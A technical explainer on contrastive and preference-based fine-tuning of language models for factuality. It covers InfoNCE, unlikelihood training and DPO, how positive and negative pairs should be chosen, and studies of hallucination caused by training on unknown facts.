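# Contrastive fine-tuning of language models for factuality: choosing the positive and negative examples

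## Why contrastive learning needs different pairs for text than for images and graphs

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing examples. The network receives an example (the anchor), another that should count as the same thing (the positive), and one or more that should count as different (the negatives). Training moves the anchor and the positive closer together in the network's internal representation and moves the negatives away from the anchor. The method developed largely in computer vision, where it let researchers train on unlabelled photographs. It has since spread to graphs, sentences and large language models.

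One use of contrastive learning in language models is to reduce hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as text that reads fluently but is false or unsupported by the evidence. They distinguish factuality from faithfulness. Factuality is agreement with the world, so a model that names Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia fails this standard. Faithfulness is agreement with what the user supplied, which here means a document. Text can meet either standard and fail the other. For example, a summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful but false, while one that adds a correct date from the model's memory when the source gives none is factual but unfaithful.

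Contrastive fine-tuning for factuality takes a model that already writes well and trains it further on pairs of statements, with a true one as the positive and a false one as the negative. Although the idea carries over easily from images, text needs a different way of getting pairs because of how the training uses them.

### The InfoNCE loss

A loss is the number that training drives down. The standard one in contrastive learning is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. It sets the network a multiple-choice test: given the anchor, pick the positive out of a line-up that also contains K negatives. With the positive and the negatives written separately below the line, as in *SimCSE++* (2023), the loss for one anchor is

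$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s(a,n_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $a$, $p$ and $n_1, \dots, n_K$ are the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network produces for the anchor, the positive and the K negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, chosen by the experimenter, that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The logarithm is natural. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the positive, so the loss is near zero when that probability is near one.

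A negative with high similarity produces a much larger loss than one with low similarity. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the positive has similarity 0.9, so its term is $e^{9}$, or about 8,103. If the only negative has similarity 0.1, its term is $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. The network then picks the positive with probability 0.9997, and the loss is about 0.0003. If the negative instead has similarity 0.85 and the positive stays the same, the negative's term is $e^{8.5}$, or about 4,915. The probability drops to 0.62 and the loss rises to about 0.47, some 1,400 times larger.

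How much the network learns from a negative depends on how hard the loss pushes it away, which is proportional to the negative's share of the loss's denominator. That share is 0.0003 for the negative with similarity 0.1 and 0.38 for the one with similarity 0.85. If a batch contained a hundred negatives at 0.1 and one at 0.85, the one at 0.85 would still supply about 95% of the total push. A negative like this, which the model has difficulty distinguishing from a positive, is called a hard negative. How much it dominates depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the losses for the negatives at 0.1 and 0.85 would be 0.37 and 0.67, so the hard negative would hardly stand out.

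Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this weighting in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. They trained image networks with their version of InfoNCE and with two other losses that do not weight negatives by difficulty. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using only the learned representations. Accuracy was 63.9% with InfoNCE, and 50.9% and 51.6% with the other two losses. Adding a separate rule for selecting fairly hard negatives raised those two results to between 57% and 58%, which is strong evidence that the networks learn mainly from hard negatives.

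The same arithmetic can make false negatives harmful. A false negative is a correct example labelled "negative". At similarity 0.1 it does almost no harm, because it gets almost no push. At 0.85 it gets the full push, and the network learns to separate two examples that belong together. Labelling mistakes therefore do the most harm in the pairs that teach the network the most. A correct statement with the wrong label is likely to be in one of these pairs, because it means nearly the same as the anchor and so sits close to it.

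*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows that the optimal score for a candidate increases with the candidate's probability given the anchor, divided by its probability in general. A perfectly trained network has therefore learned which things the maker of the pairs tends to put together. The loss has no term for truth, so training can teach the model about truth only through the choice of pairs.

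### Pairs for images and graphs

A short program can make the pairs for photographs without any labels. SimCLR, developed by Chen and colleagues, takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two copies of the same photograph form a positive pair, and the other 2(N−1) copies in the batch serve as negatives. A batch of 8,192 photographs therefore gives each copy 16,382 negatives. A simple classifier on top of the largest SimCLR network reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a smaller, standard network trained entirely with labels.

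The procedure assumes that the alteration preserves what matters. For example, half a dog is still recognisably a dog. It also assumes that everything else in the batch is different from the anchor, which is not strictly true. ImageNet has a thousand categories, so in a random batch of 8,192 images, about sixteen of those 16,382 negatives show the same kind of object as the anchor. SimCLR evidently works despite this.

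Even with photographs, the choice of alteration needs care. Two crops of the same picture usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues suspect that a network trained on crops alone can match them by colour without recognising any object. A shortcut is a feature like this, which separates positives from negatives but isn't what the model was meant to learn. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. Doing well at the multiple-choice test is also weak evidence that the network has learned useful features. When Chen and colleagues dropped the normalisation that turns a plain dot product into a cosine similarity, the network picked the right positive about 92% of the time, up from about 88% in the best normalised setting, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 64.4% to 57%.

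The model also learns to ignore whatever the alteration changes between the anchor and the positive. One experiment included rotation among the alterations, so that a picture and its rotated copy counted as the same. From the layer where the loss applied, a classifier could recover the angle only 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From an earlier layer, it could recover the angle 67.6% of the time.

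The first assumption is harder to defend for graphs. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by bonds or people connected by acquaintance. *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced GraphCL, a counterpart to SimCLR that makes positives by changing the graph at random. One change drops a fifth of the nodes along with their edges, on the assumption that a few missing nodes do not alter what the graph means. Another adds or removes a fifth of the edges, on the assumption that somewhat different connections do not alter the meaning either.

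Dropping nodes helped fairly generally. Changing edges helped on social networks and on a set of proteins, but it hurt at every strength tested on NCI1, a set of 4,110 chemical compounds. *AutoGCL* (2021) later rated the contribution of GraphCL's edge changes as very limited and sometimes negative. You and colleagues attribute the harm on NCI1 to chemistry. Adding or removing one acquaintance changes a social network little, but an edge in a molecule is a covalent bond, and removing one can produce a different compound or one that cannot exist. A small edit can likewise turn a statement of fact into a different statement.

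### What two views should share

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) propose a rule for choosing pairs, which they call the InfoMin principle. The two versions of an example (called "views") should share the information that the task needs and as little else as possible.

Their formal statement uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells about another. Let $x$ be the original example, $y$ the label that one eventually wants to predict, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two views. Each view must keep everything that the original reveals about the label:

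$$I(v_1;y) = I(v_2;y) = I(x;y)$$

The best pair of views that meets this condition is the one with the smallest $I(v_1;v_2)$. Views that share too little lack information the task requires, while views that share too much let the network match them on irrelevant details. Tian and colleagues measured this tradeoff by cutting two small patches out of one photograph and moving them apart. Accuracy on a later classification task rose with distance as the patches stopped sharing local detail, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell.

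Applying the principle requires knowing the task, and a toy experiment in the same paper shows how much this matters. The experiment used videos of handwritten digits drifting across a background photograph, with pairs of views that shared the digit, its position, the background, or some combination. When the views shared only the digit, a classifier using the learned representation misread 16.8% of digits. When they shared the digit, position and background, it misread 88.8%, about as bad as guessing among ten digits. Both views still contained the digit, but the background was apparently easier to match, so the representation left the digit out.

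### Why facts break the recipe

One could take the sentence "Riyadh is the capital of Saudi Arabia" as an anchor and try to make a positive and a negative automatically, as SimCLR would.

A positive example must reword the sentence without changing its meaning. Random word changes are unsafe because replacing "Riyadh" with "Jeddah" in "Riyadh is the capital of Saudi Arabia" changes one word in seven and makes the sentence false. "The Saudis govern their country from Riyadh, which has the status of capital" changes far more of the wording and is still true. The amount of change is therefore hardly a guide to whether a factual sentence is still true, though it is at least a rough guide to whether a photograph's content has survived. Molecular graphs pose a similar problem, since changing one covalent bond can produce a different molecule, but a chemist can check a molecule against the rules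 of valence. A program has no comparable rule for finding the words in a sentence that carry the fact.

Negatives are no easier to obtain. The batch supplies other sentences, and the usual theory assumes they are unrelated to the anchor; *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), for instance, defines negatives as independent draws from the data. One such draw for the sentence about Riyadh might be "Plastic pollution disrupts ocean ecosystems", which is off-topic but also true. The model can reject it by noticing that one sentence is about the sea and the other about a capital city. This negative will therefore be somewhere near the 0.1 of the worked example, where the model learns almost nothing from it. The model would learn something about facts from the sentence with Jeddah in it. Independent draws from a large body of text will almost never pair that sentence with its true counterpart,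 so a person or a model has to write it.

In terms of the InfoMin principle, the truth of a statement corresponds to the digit in the toy video, and its subject matter corresponds to the background. Two answers to the same question may both be correct, but they also share names, vocabulary and a topic, which are easier for a model to match. The analogy is loose, since a toy video is very different from prose, but it does predict the right kind of failure. A model trained on carelessly chosen pairs becomes good at recognizing what a sentence is about rather than whether it is true.

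*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) found that leaving a sentence's words unchanged worked better than editing them, the text counterpart of cropping a photograph, for training text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and similar tools use to compare sentences. The paper trained the language model BERT on a million sentences from English Wikipedia and scored it by the rank correlation, times 100, between its similarities and human ratings of sentence pairs. Deleting one word from the sentence gave a score of 75.9, replacing one word with a synonym 77.4, and cutting away a tenth of the sentence 77.8. Passing the unchanged sentence through the network twice gave 82.5. Both passes used dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random tenth of certain internal signals, so the two resulting vectors differed slightly. When the same signals were switched off both times, the vectors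 were identical and the score fell to 43.6.

The best automatically generated positive for a sentence turned out to be the sentence itself plus some noise. This works well for embeddings, but it leaves the difficulty unsolved because such a pair doesn't show one fact in two different wordings.

Gao and colleagues then used natural language inference datasets, in which an annotator reads a premise and writes one sentence that must be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that must be false. Using the true sentences as positives raised the score to 84.9, and adding the false ones as hard negatives raised it to 86.2. Adding the "might be true" sentences to the negatives lowered it to 85.3. This drop fits the earlier point about doubtful negatives that lie close to the anchor, although these differences are about a point on one development set.

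In a side experiment, they used the contradictions as *positives*, which trained the model to treat a premise and a sentence incompatible with it as the same thing. The model still scored 77.6, about the same as when the positives were made by replacing a word with its synonym. If the benchmark depended much on truth, this training should have lowered the score sharply. But a statement and its denial share a subject and many words, and a similarity benchmark mostly measures that overlap, so two sentences that repeat the same myth would also get full marks.

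In *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024) tested whether better labels could bring out any information about truth in text embeddings. For each of 2,000 biomedical questions, they collected three true statements and had a language model write eight misleading ones. They found that BERT's embeddings did not separate the two kinds of statement well enough, and attributed this to BERT being trained to capture context and meaning rather than truthfulness. They then used the labels to train an additional layer contrastively, and passed its output to a classifier that also used neighbouring statements.

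Contrastive training raised the classifier's average recall, the share of each class that it found, from 0.51 to 0.82 on the training data. On unseen test statements, recall rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, and precision fell from 0.56 to 0.54. Most of the gain therefore did not carry over to new statements. The test was, if anything, lenient, because statements about the same question could appear in both the training and the test portion. However, the scores do not measure truth alone, because the labels also distinguished three kinds of true statement by source. The embedding model is also old and small, and larger models may well represent truth better. Still, Nonkes and colleagues had labels for true and false, which batches of Wikipedia sentences lack, and recall on unseen statements rose by only three points.

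### The order of the work

Anyone training a model for factuality therefore has to construct the pairs deliberately.

The loss comes first because it determines how a pair changes the model. InfoNCE changes representations, whereas a preference loss such as direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the probabilities of whole answers. In a preference loss, the prompt is the anchor, and the positive and negative are called the chosen and rejected responses. The positives come next. They must be true and should also relate to the model's existing knowledge. Negatives can come from editing true statements, retrieving plausible wrong ones, instructing a model to make errors, or collecting the errors that the model makes without being instructed to.

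The next step after building the pairs is to check them for false negatives and for shortcuts, such as a consistent difference in length or tone between the positive and negative examples. How similar the two examples should be also matters, since a near-copy isolates the error while a freely written alternative introduces many other differences. The last step is to test whether the model states fewer falsehoods, because a falling loss only shows that it has learned to tell the positive and negative examples apart.

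## What each training loss does with a pair

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden state, and uses that vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. A loss can use a pair to change the hidden states, the probabilities of single tokens, or the probability of a whole answer.

Our example is a pair of sentences about the French footballer Thierry Henry: "Thierry Henry was born in Paris" and "Thierry Henry was born in Montreal". We assume that the Paris sentence is true and that each city is one token.

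### InfoNCE on hidden states

InfoNCE compares vectors, so each sentence needs one, which can simply be the average of the hidden states over its tokens. The anchor could be another true sentence, such as "Henry's birthplace is Paris", with the pair's Paris sentence as the positive and its Montreal sentence as the negative.

Nothing in this loss refers to the words that the model writes. A model trained on it alone could separate the vectors perfectly and forget how to form a sentence. Experimenters therefore add it to ordinary next-token training:

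$$L = -\sum_{k} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) + \lambda L_{\text{InfoNCE}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the true answer, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the contrastive term. Only that term uses the false answer. CLIFF (for summaries) and MixCL (for conversation) both combine next-token training with a contrastive term in this general way.

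InfoNCE suits learning a good representation, such as one that a classifier can use to flag false statements. It also works well when a true statement has many false versions, because the loss accepts any number of negatives. It has a less direct effect on the text the model writes.

### Unlikelihood training

Next-token training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, and lowers the others only because probabilities must sum to one. It has no way to single out one token as wrong. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty that does. At position $t$, with a set $C$ of marked tokens, the loss is

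$$L_t = -\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - \pi(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term rewards the correct token $x_t$. The second term grows as the model gives more probability to a marked token, and $\alpha$ sets this term's weight. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) treats $\alpha$ as a setting to tune for each task and dataset. In the example, the correct token after "Thierry Henry was born in" is "Paris" and the marked token is "Montreal".

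The penalty affects the remaining tokens through the raw scores that the model computes for every token. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the model gives Montreal a probability of 0.6 and Paris 0.3. The formula that Welleck and colleagues derive then gives the following pushes on the scores.

| Token | Probability | Next-token training alone | With unlikelihood, α = 1 |
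|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | +0.70 | +1.15 |
| Montreal | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| All others together | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 |

The penalty doubles the push against Montreal and strengthens the push for Paris, but it also pushes Lyon up instead of down, even though Lyon is just as wrong as Montreal. With $\alpha$ at 1, this reversal happens whenever the marked token has a probability above 0.5, which is when the model is most confident in the wrong answer. The effect on Lyon is small here, and Paris gains far more, but the penalty does not distinguish true unmarked tokens from false ones.

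Welleck and colleagues were trying to reduce repetition rather than factual errors. When a model of the time always picked its most probable next token, 43% of the short phrases in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. In one version of their training, they penalised tokens that had already appeared in the context, which a program can find without any labels. In a second version, they let the model continue a passage and penalised the repeated phrases in its own output. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced the repetition. The results are good evidence that the penalty suppresses the tokens it is applied to, but they don't show that it improves factuality, because a program that can find repeated phrases cannot tell whether a model has named the wrong city.

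The exact form of the penalty matters. A simpler option is to minimise the log-probability of the bad text directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried this as a baseline in *Direct Preference Optimization*, while also maximising the log-probability of preferred answers. On summaries of forum posts, the trained model produced strings such as "when when when when", which they blame on the unconstrained minimisation. The gradients support this explanation. For a marked token with probability $p$, the penalty of Welleck and colleagues lowers the token's score with a gradient proportional to $p$, which shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. With direct minimisation, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$. At a probability of 0.001, these factors are 0.001 and 0.999, so direct minimisation keeps lowering the score at almost full strength long after the model has stopped producing the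 token.

Unlikelihood training is suited to data where the exact location of the error is known, such as a true sentence with one name swapped. It is poorly suited to whole false answers in which the errors aren't marked, because penalising every token of the Montreal sentence, for example, would also penalise "was born in", which should stay likely for the Paris sentence.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization needs only a verdict on two whole answers. Its basic quantity is the log-probability of an answer. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

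$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 thus has a probability of 0.05 and a log-probability of about −3.0. Every extra token can only lower the total, so a long answer usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its merits. DPO deals with this by measuring change. Before training starts, the experimenter sets aside a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $y_w$ as the chosen response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the quantity of interest is

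$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is how far training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training raises the chosen log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one by 3, then $\Delta$ is 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47.

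The positive number $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its reference. Its role is easiest to see in the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest; training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ the opposite way. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference terms have no gradient because the reference model never changes. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

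The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the pair's weight. It starts at one half and shrinks as the gap widens. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one must grow by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. That is 81 when $\beta$ is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, and about 3.5 billion at their default of 0.1. A pair therefore keeps changing the model for much longer when $\beta$ is small.

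At the start of training, $\Delta$ is 0 for every pair, and the gradient reduces to

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight of one half, regardless of difficulty, whereas InfoNCE puts nearly all its weight on hard negatives. A model that already gives Paris a thousand times the probability of Montreal gets the same weight on this pair as a model that gives Montreal the higher probability, because the weight depends on how the probabilities have changed since training began, not on their initial values. Selecting pairs that the model still gets wrong is therefore up to whoever builds the data.

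DPO is convenient when the data consist of complete answers and a person or another model can judge which is better without identifying the error. However, it requires a second set of log-probabilities from the reference model, and its training signal is less precise. If one in ten sentences in the rejected answer is false, the loss lowers the probability of the whole answer.

### What cancels inside a pair

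The vagueness depends on how much text the two answers share and where they share it. In the Henry pair, the log-probability of each sentence is a sum over its tokens. The terms for "Thierry Henry was born in" are the same on both sides, since the model computes them from the same preceding text. In the difference they cancel exactly, both at the start and at every later step, which leaves

$$\log \pi(\text{Paris} \mid \ldots \text{born in}) - \log \pi(\text{Montreal} \mid \ldots \text{born in})$$

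The first step pushes the raw score for Paris at that position up by $\beta/2$, pushes the score for Montreal down by $\beta/2$, and leaves the score for Lyon unchanged, whatever probabilities the model began with. Even with a pair this clean, DPO trains only the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses. In a real network, the scores can't move independently, so the probability of the chosen response may fall along with that of the rejected one, an effect called likelihood displacement.

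If both sentences continue with "and played for Arsenal", the model predicts those words after "Paris" in one case and after "Montreal" in the other, so their terms do not cancel. For example, if the model gives "Arsenal" a probability of 0.30 in the Paris sentence and 0.25 in the Montreal sentence, DPO pushes the score of "Arsenal" up in proportion to 0.70 after Paris and down in proportion to 0.75 after Montreal. The two pushes largely offset each other because they act on similar hidden states through the same weights, but a small push against "Arsenal" remains. Part of the training signal from a pair about a birthplace therefore goes into discouraging a statement about a football club. Putting the differing word last, or cutting both sentences off after it, avoids this.

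### Features that differ on average

At the start of training, the average update over many pairs is $\beta/2$ times the difference between the average gradient of the chosen log-probabilities and that of the rejected ones. What the two sides share on average cancels, leaving their average differences, including ones unrelated to truth.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, make this precise for a simplified model. They describe each answer by a fixed list of features $\phi$, such as its accuracy, its length or its politeness, and let the probability of an answer be proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, so that $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. The gradient of the log-probability difference is then just the difference in features, and the first DPO step changes the weights in proportion to

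$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. Take a dataset in which every chosen answer is true and every rejected answer is false, so that truth, scored 1 or 0, differs by 1 on average. If 70% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones mention a year, that feature differs by 0.3. From the first step, the weight on mentioning a year grows at three tenths of the rate of the weight on truth. The model is learning to give years, and the loss contains nothing to make them the right years.

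A feature can also gain weight when its average is the same in the positive and negative examples. Using a linear approximation to the loss, Moya and colleagues prove that the optimum generally gives such a feature some weight if its difference within pairs correlates with the difference in a feature that matters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) stress that collecting more pairs from the same source fixes neither problem, since both come from the make-up of the data, not its amount. A real network has no fixed list of features, so the simplified model cannot predict how large the effect will be. But the problem begins at the start of training, and the formula for that stage holds for any network.

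*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared two sets of pairs with the same prompts and the same difference in quality. In the first set, one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. The second set came from a larger pool of models and a judge. The training curves differed substantially, which the paper attributes to DPO exploiting systematic traces that the two models in the first set left in their answers.

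Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, show that this can reduce accuracy. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles. They then ran DPO on 52,582 pairs, each with a prepared answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the prepared ones only in style. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles was 56.2% before DPO. With the learning rate of the original DPO paper, it reached at most 52.8% during DPO training. At half that rate it peaked at 56.0% and ended at 54.6%, and at a quarter it ended at 56.3%. The pairs combined a consistent difference in style with a large share of false negatives, so the drop cannot be attributed to style alone.

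### What separating hidden states guarantees

DPO and unlikelihood training act on probabilities, from which the model draws its words. InfoNCE acts one stage earlier, and the connection between that stage and the words is looser than it looks. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write out the standard calculation. The model multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row per token, and this gives the raw scores. The odds of Paris against Montreal are therefore

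$$\frac{\pi(\text{Paris})}{\pi(\text{Montreal})} = e^{(W_{\text{Paris}} - W_{\text{Montreal}})\cdot h}$$

Only movement of $h$ along the direction $W_{\text{Paris}} - W_{\text{Montreal}}$ changes these odds. In a toy model with two-dimensional hidden states where this direction is $(1, 0)$, the odds at $h = (2, 1)$ are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. Moving the state four units to $(2, 5)$ leaves the odds unchanged, while moving it one unit to $(3, 1)$ raises them to about 20 to 1. InfoNCE rewards separating the vectors whether or not the movement affects the choice of city.

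The model predicts the city from the hidden state after "born in". That state is identical in the two sentences because the preceding words are the same, so no loss can separate it. InfoNCE can separate only the states after "Paris" and "Montreal", which affect how the sentence continues but not which city the model predicts. Averaging over the whole sentence helps little, because the shared opening contributes the same states to both averages.

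The method may still work. All the hidden states depend on the same weights, so separating the later ones will also change the earlier one, perhaps usefully. A model that represents true and false statements more distinctly may also learn more easily from the next-token term. However, the loss guarantees neither effect. The experiment by Nonkes and colleagues offers limited support, because their contrastively trained layer barely improved the classification of unseen statements and they did not test generated text.

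### Iter-AHMCL

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Iter-AHMCL*, trained the hidden states of language models to reduce hallucination, using plain distances between states instead of InfoNCE. Their pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and responses, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. For each instruction and response, they made two further versions by adding the prompt "Please give a truthful answer" to one and "Please give an untruthful answer" to the other, leaving the response unchanged.

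They first trained two guidance models. The loss for the "positive" model, with the weights they report, is

$$L = \lVert R^+ - R^-\rVert + 10\,\lVert R - R^+\rVert - \lVert R - R^-\rVert$$

where $R$, $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the hidden states for the plain, "truthful" and "untruthful" versions, taken from layers 10 to 20 of the network. The "negative" model swaps the roles of the two prompts. The model that they wanted to improve then learned to bring its states for the plain version close to the positive model's states and away from the negative model's. After each round, the best version so far became the new positive model.

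As printed, the formula gives a loss of zero once $R$ equals $R^+$, because the first and last terms cancel. This holds however near or far the "untruthful" state is. The loss therefore rewards making the plain version resemble the "truthful" one, but gives no net reward for separating either from the "untruthful" one.

Wu and colleagues evaluated the result on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. They measured the percentage of questions on which the model gave the true option a higher log-probability than the false ones. Their method builds on LoRRA, an earlier method for editing hidden states.

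| Model | Original | LoRRA | Iter-AHMCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 51.3 |
| Alpaca | 28.1 | 23.4 | 31.5 |
| LLaMA3 | 21.7 | 26.8 | 27.1 |

The gain for LLaMA2 is large, though LoRRA alone accounts for about four fifths of it. For LLaMA3, the advantage over LoRRA is two questions. Wu and colleagues also chose the best version in each round by its TruthfulQA score, which inflates the final figures by an unknown amount. Alpaca's baseline is also uncertain. It is 28.1% in the main results but 20.1% in the account of the successive rounds. The first three rounds reached 24.5%, 25.1% and 25.8%, which is an improvement if the baseline was 20.1% but a decline if it was 28.1%.

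A more basic doubt is whether the guidance models represented what they were supposed to. The negative model, meant to represent hallucination, scored 25.8% on TruthfulQA, slightly better than the positive model's 24.5%. This doubt applies mainly to the first round, because from the second round on, the positive model was the best version so far, which for LLaMA2 already scored 47.4%.

TruthfulQA scored this way also measures which ready-made answers a model prefers, not what it writes. The closest thing to a test of generated text was a set of news summaries that another language model, Qwen, rated for factual consistency. The average rating rose from 2.94 to 3.10 for LLaMA2 and from 2.96 to 3.12 for Alpaca, but fell from 3.21 to 3.17 for LLaMA3. Individual ratings varied by about one point around these averages, and the reference summaries scored about 4.7. This evidence suggests at most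 a small effect on the factuality of generated text.

The construction of the pairs suggests why. If the response in the data is "Thierry Henry was born in Montreal", then Montreal appears in both the positive and the negative, and nothing in the pair marks it as wrong. The safety labels would not help, because they mark whether a response is harmful, not whether it is accurate. The positive and negative differ only in the instruction to be truthful or untruthful. From this difference, a model can learn to respond as though it had been asked for the truth, but it cannot learn where Henry was born. This training may still help on TruthfulQA, where a model can often produce the right answer but may repeat a popular wrong one.

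## Choosing positives that match what the model already knows

A positive for factual training should be true, but a true positive can still make the model less factual. Suppose a training prompt asks for the birthplace of an obscure French goalkeeper of the 1950s, who was born in Lens. If the model's original training text hardly mentioned him, the model has no information favouring Lens over Lille or Metz. Training still raises the probability of "Lens" after this prompt, and it also makes the model more likely to name a plausible town when other prompts ask about people it has no information on.

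Positives usually come from one of four sources. They differ most in what they teach when the model lacks the fact.

| Source of the positive | Positive for the goalkeeper | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Human or reference answer | "Lens" | Naming a town without any basis for it |
| Answer written with retrieved documents | "Lens", plus his clubs and dates | The same, for several details at once |
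| The model's own correct answer | None, because the model never produces one | Nothing, because the question drops out |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Declining to answer, ideally only on questions like this one |

"Knowing" a fact here means only that the model can produce the right answer when prompted, at least some of the time.

### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect of reference answers on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Their questions came from a database of simple facts, such as the country in which a place lies. They put each question to the model after ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

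- **HighlyKnown:** the most probable answer was right with all ten sets.
- **MaybeKnown:** it was right with some sets but not all.
- **WeaklyKnown:** it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right. This group held 36% of the questions.

They fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, using supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on the right answers). The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Its score on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers and few of the Unknown ones. Leaving out the Unknown questions barely changed that peak score. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the answers, but its accuracy on held-out questions had dropped, and the drop was larger when the data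 contained a larger share of Unknown questions.

A straight line describes the relation well, accounting for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two counts are the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the dataset is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy with such a dataset fell by about that much, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places lie could cause errors about who founded a company.

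The model also lost facts it had known well. When the dataset contained only Unknown questions, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

However, training on MaybeKnown questions alone gave higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on HighlyKnown questions alone (40.5%). The difference came mostly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. A good positive therefore seems to be a fact the model has stored but does not yet retrieve reliably.

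Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers and did not test DPO. The main result has since held up in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). There, accuracy on known facts kept out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

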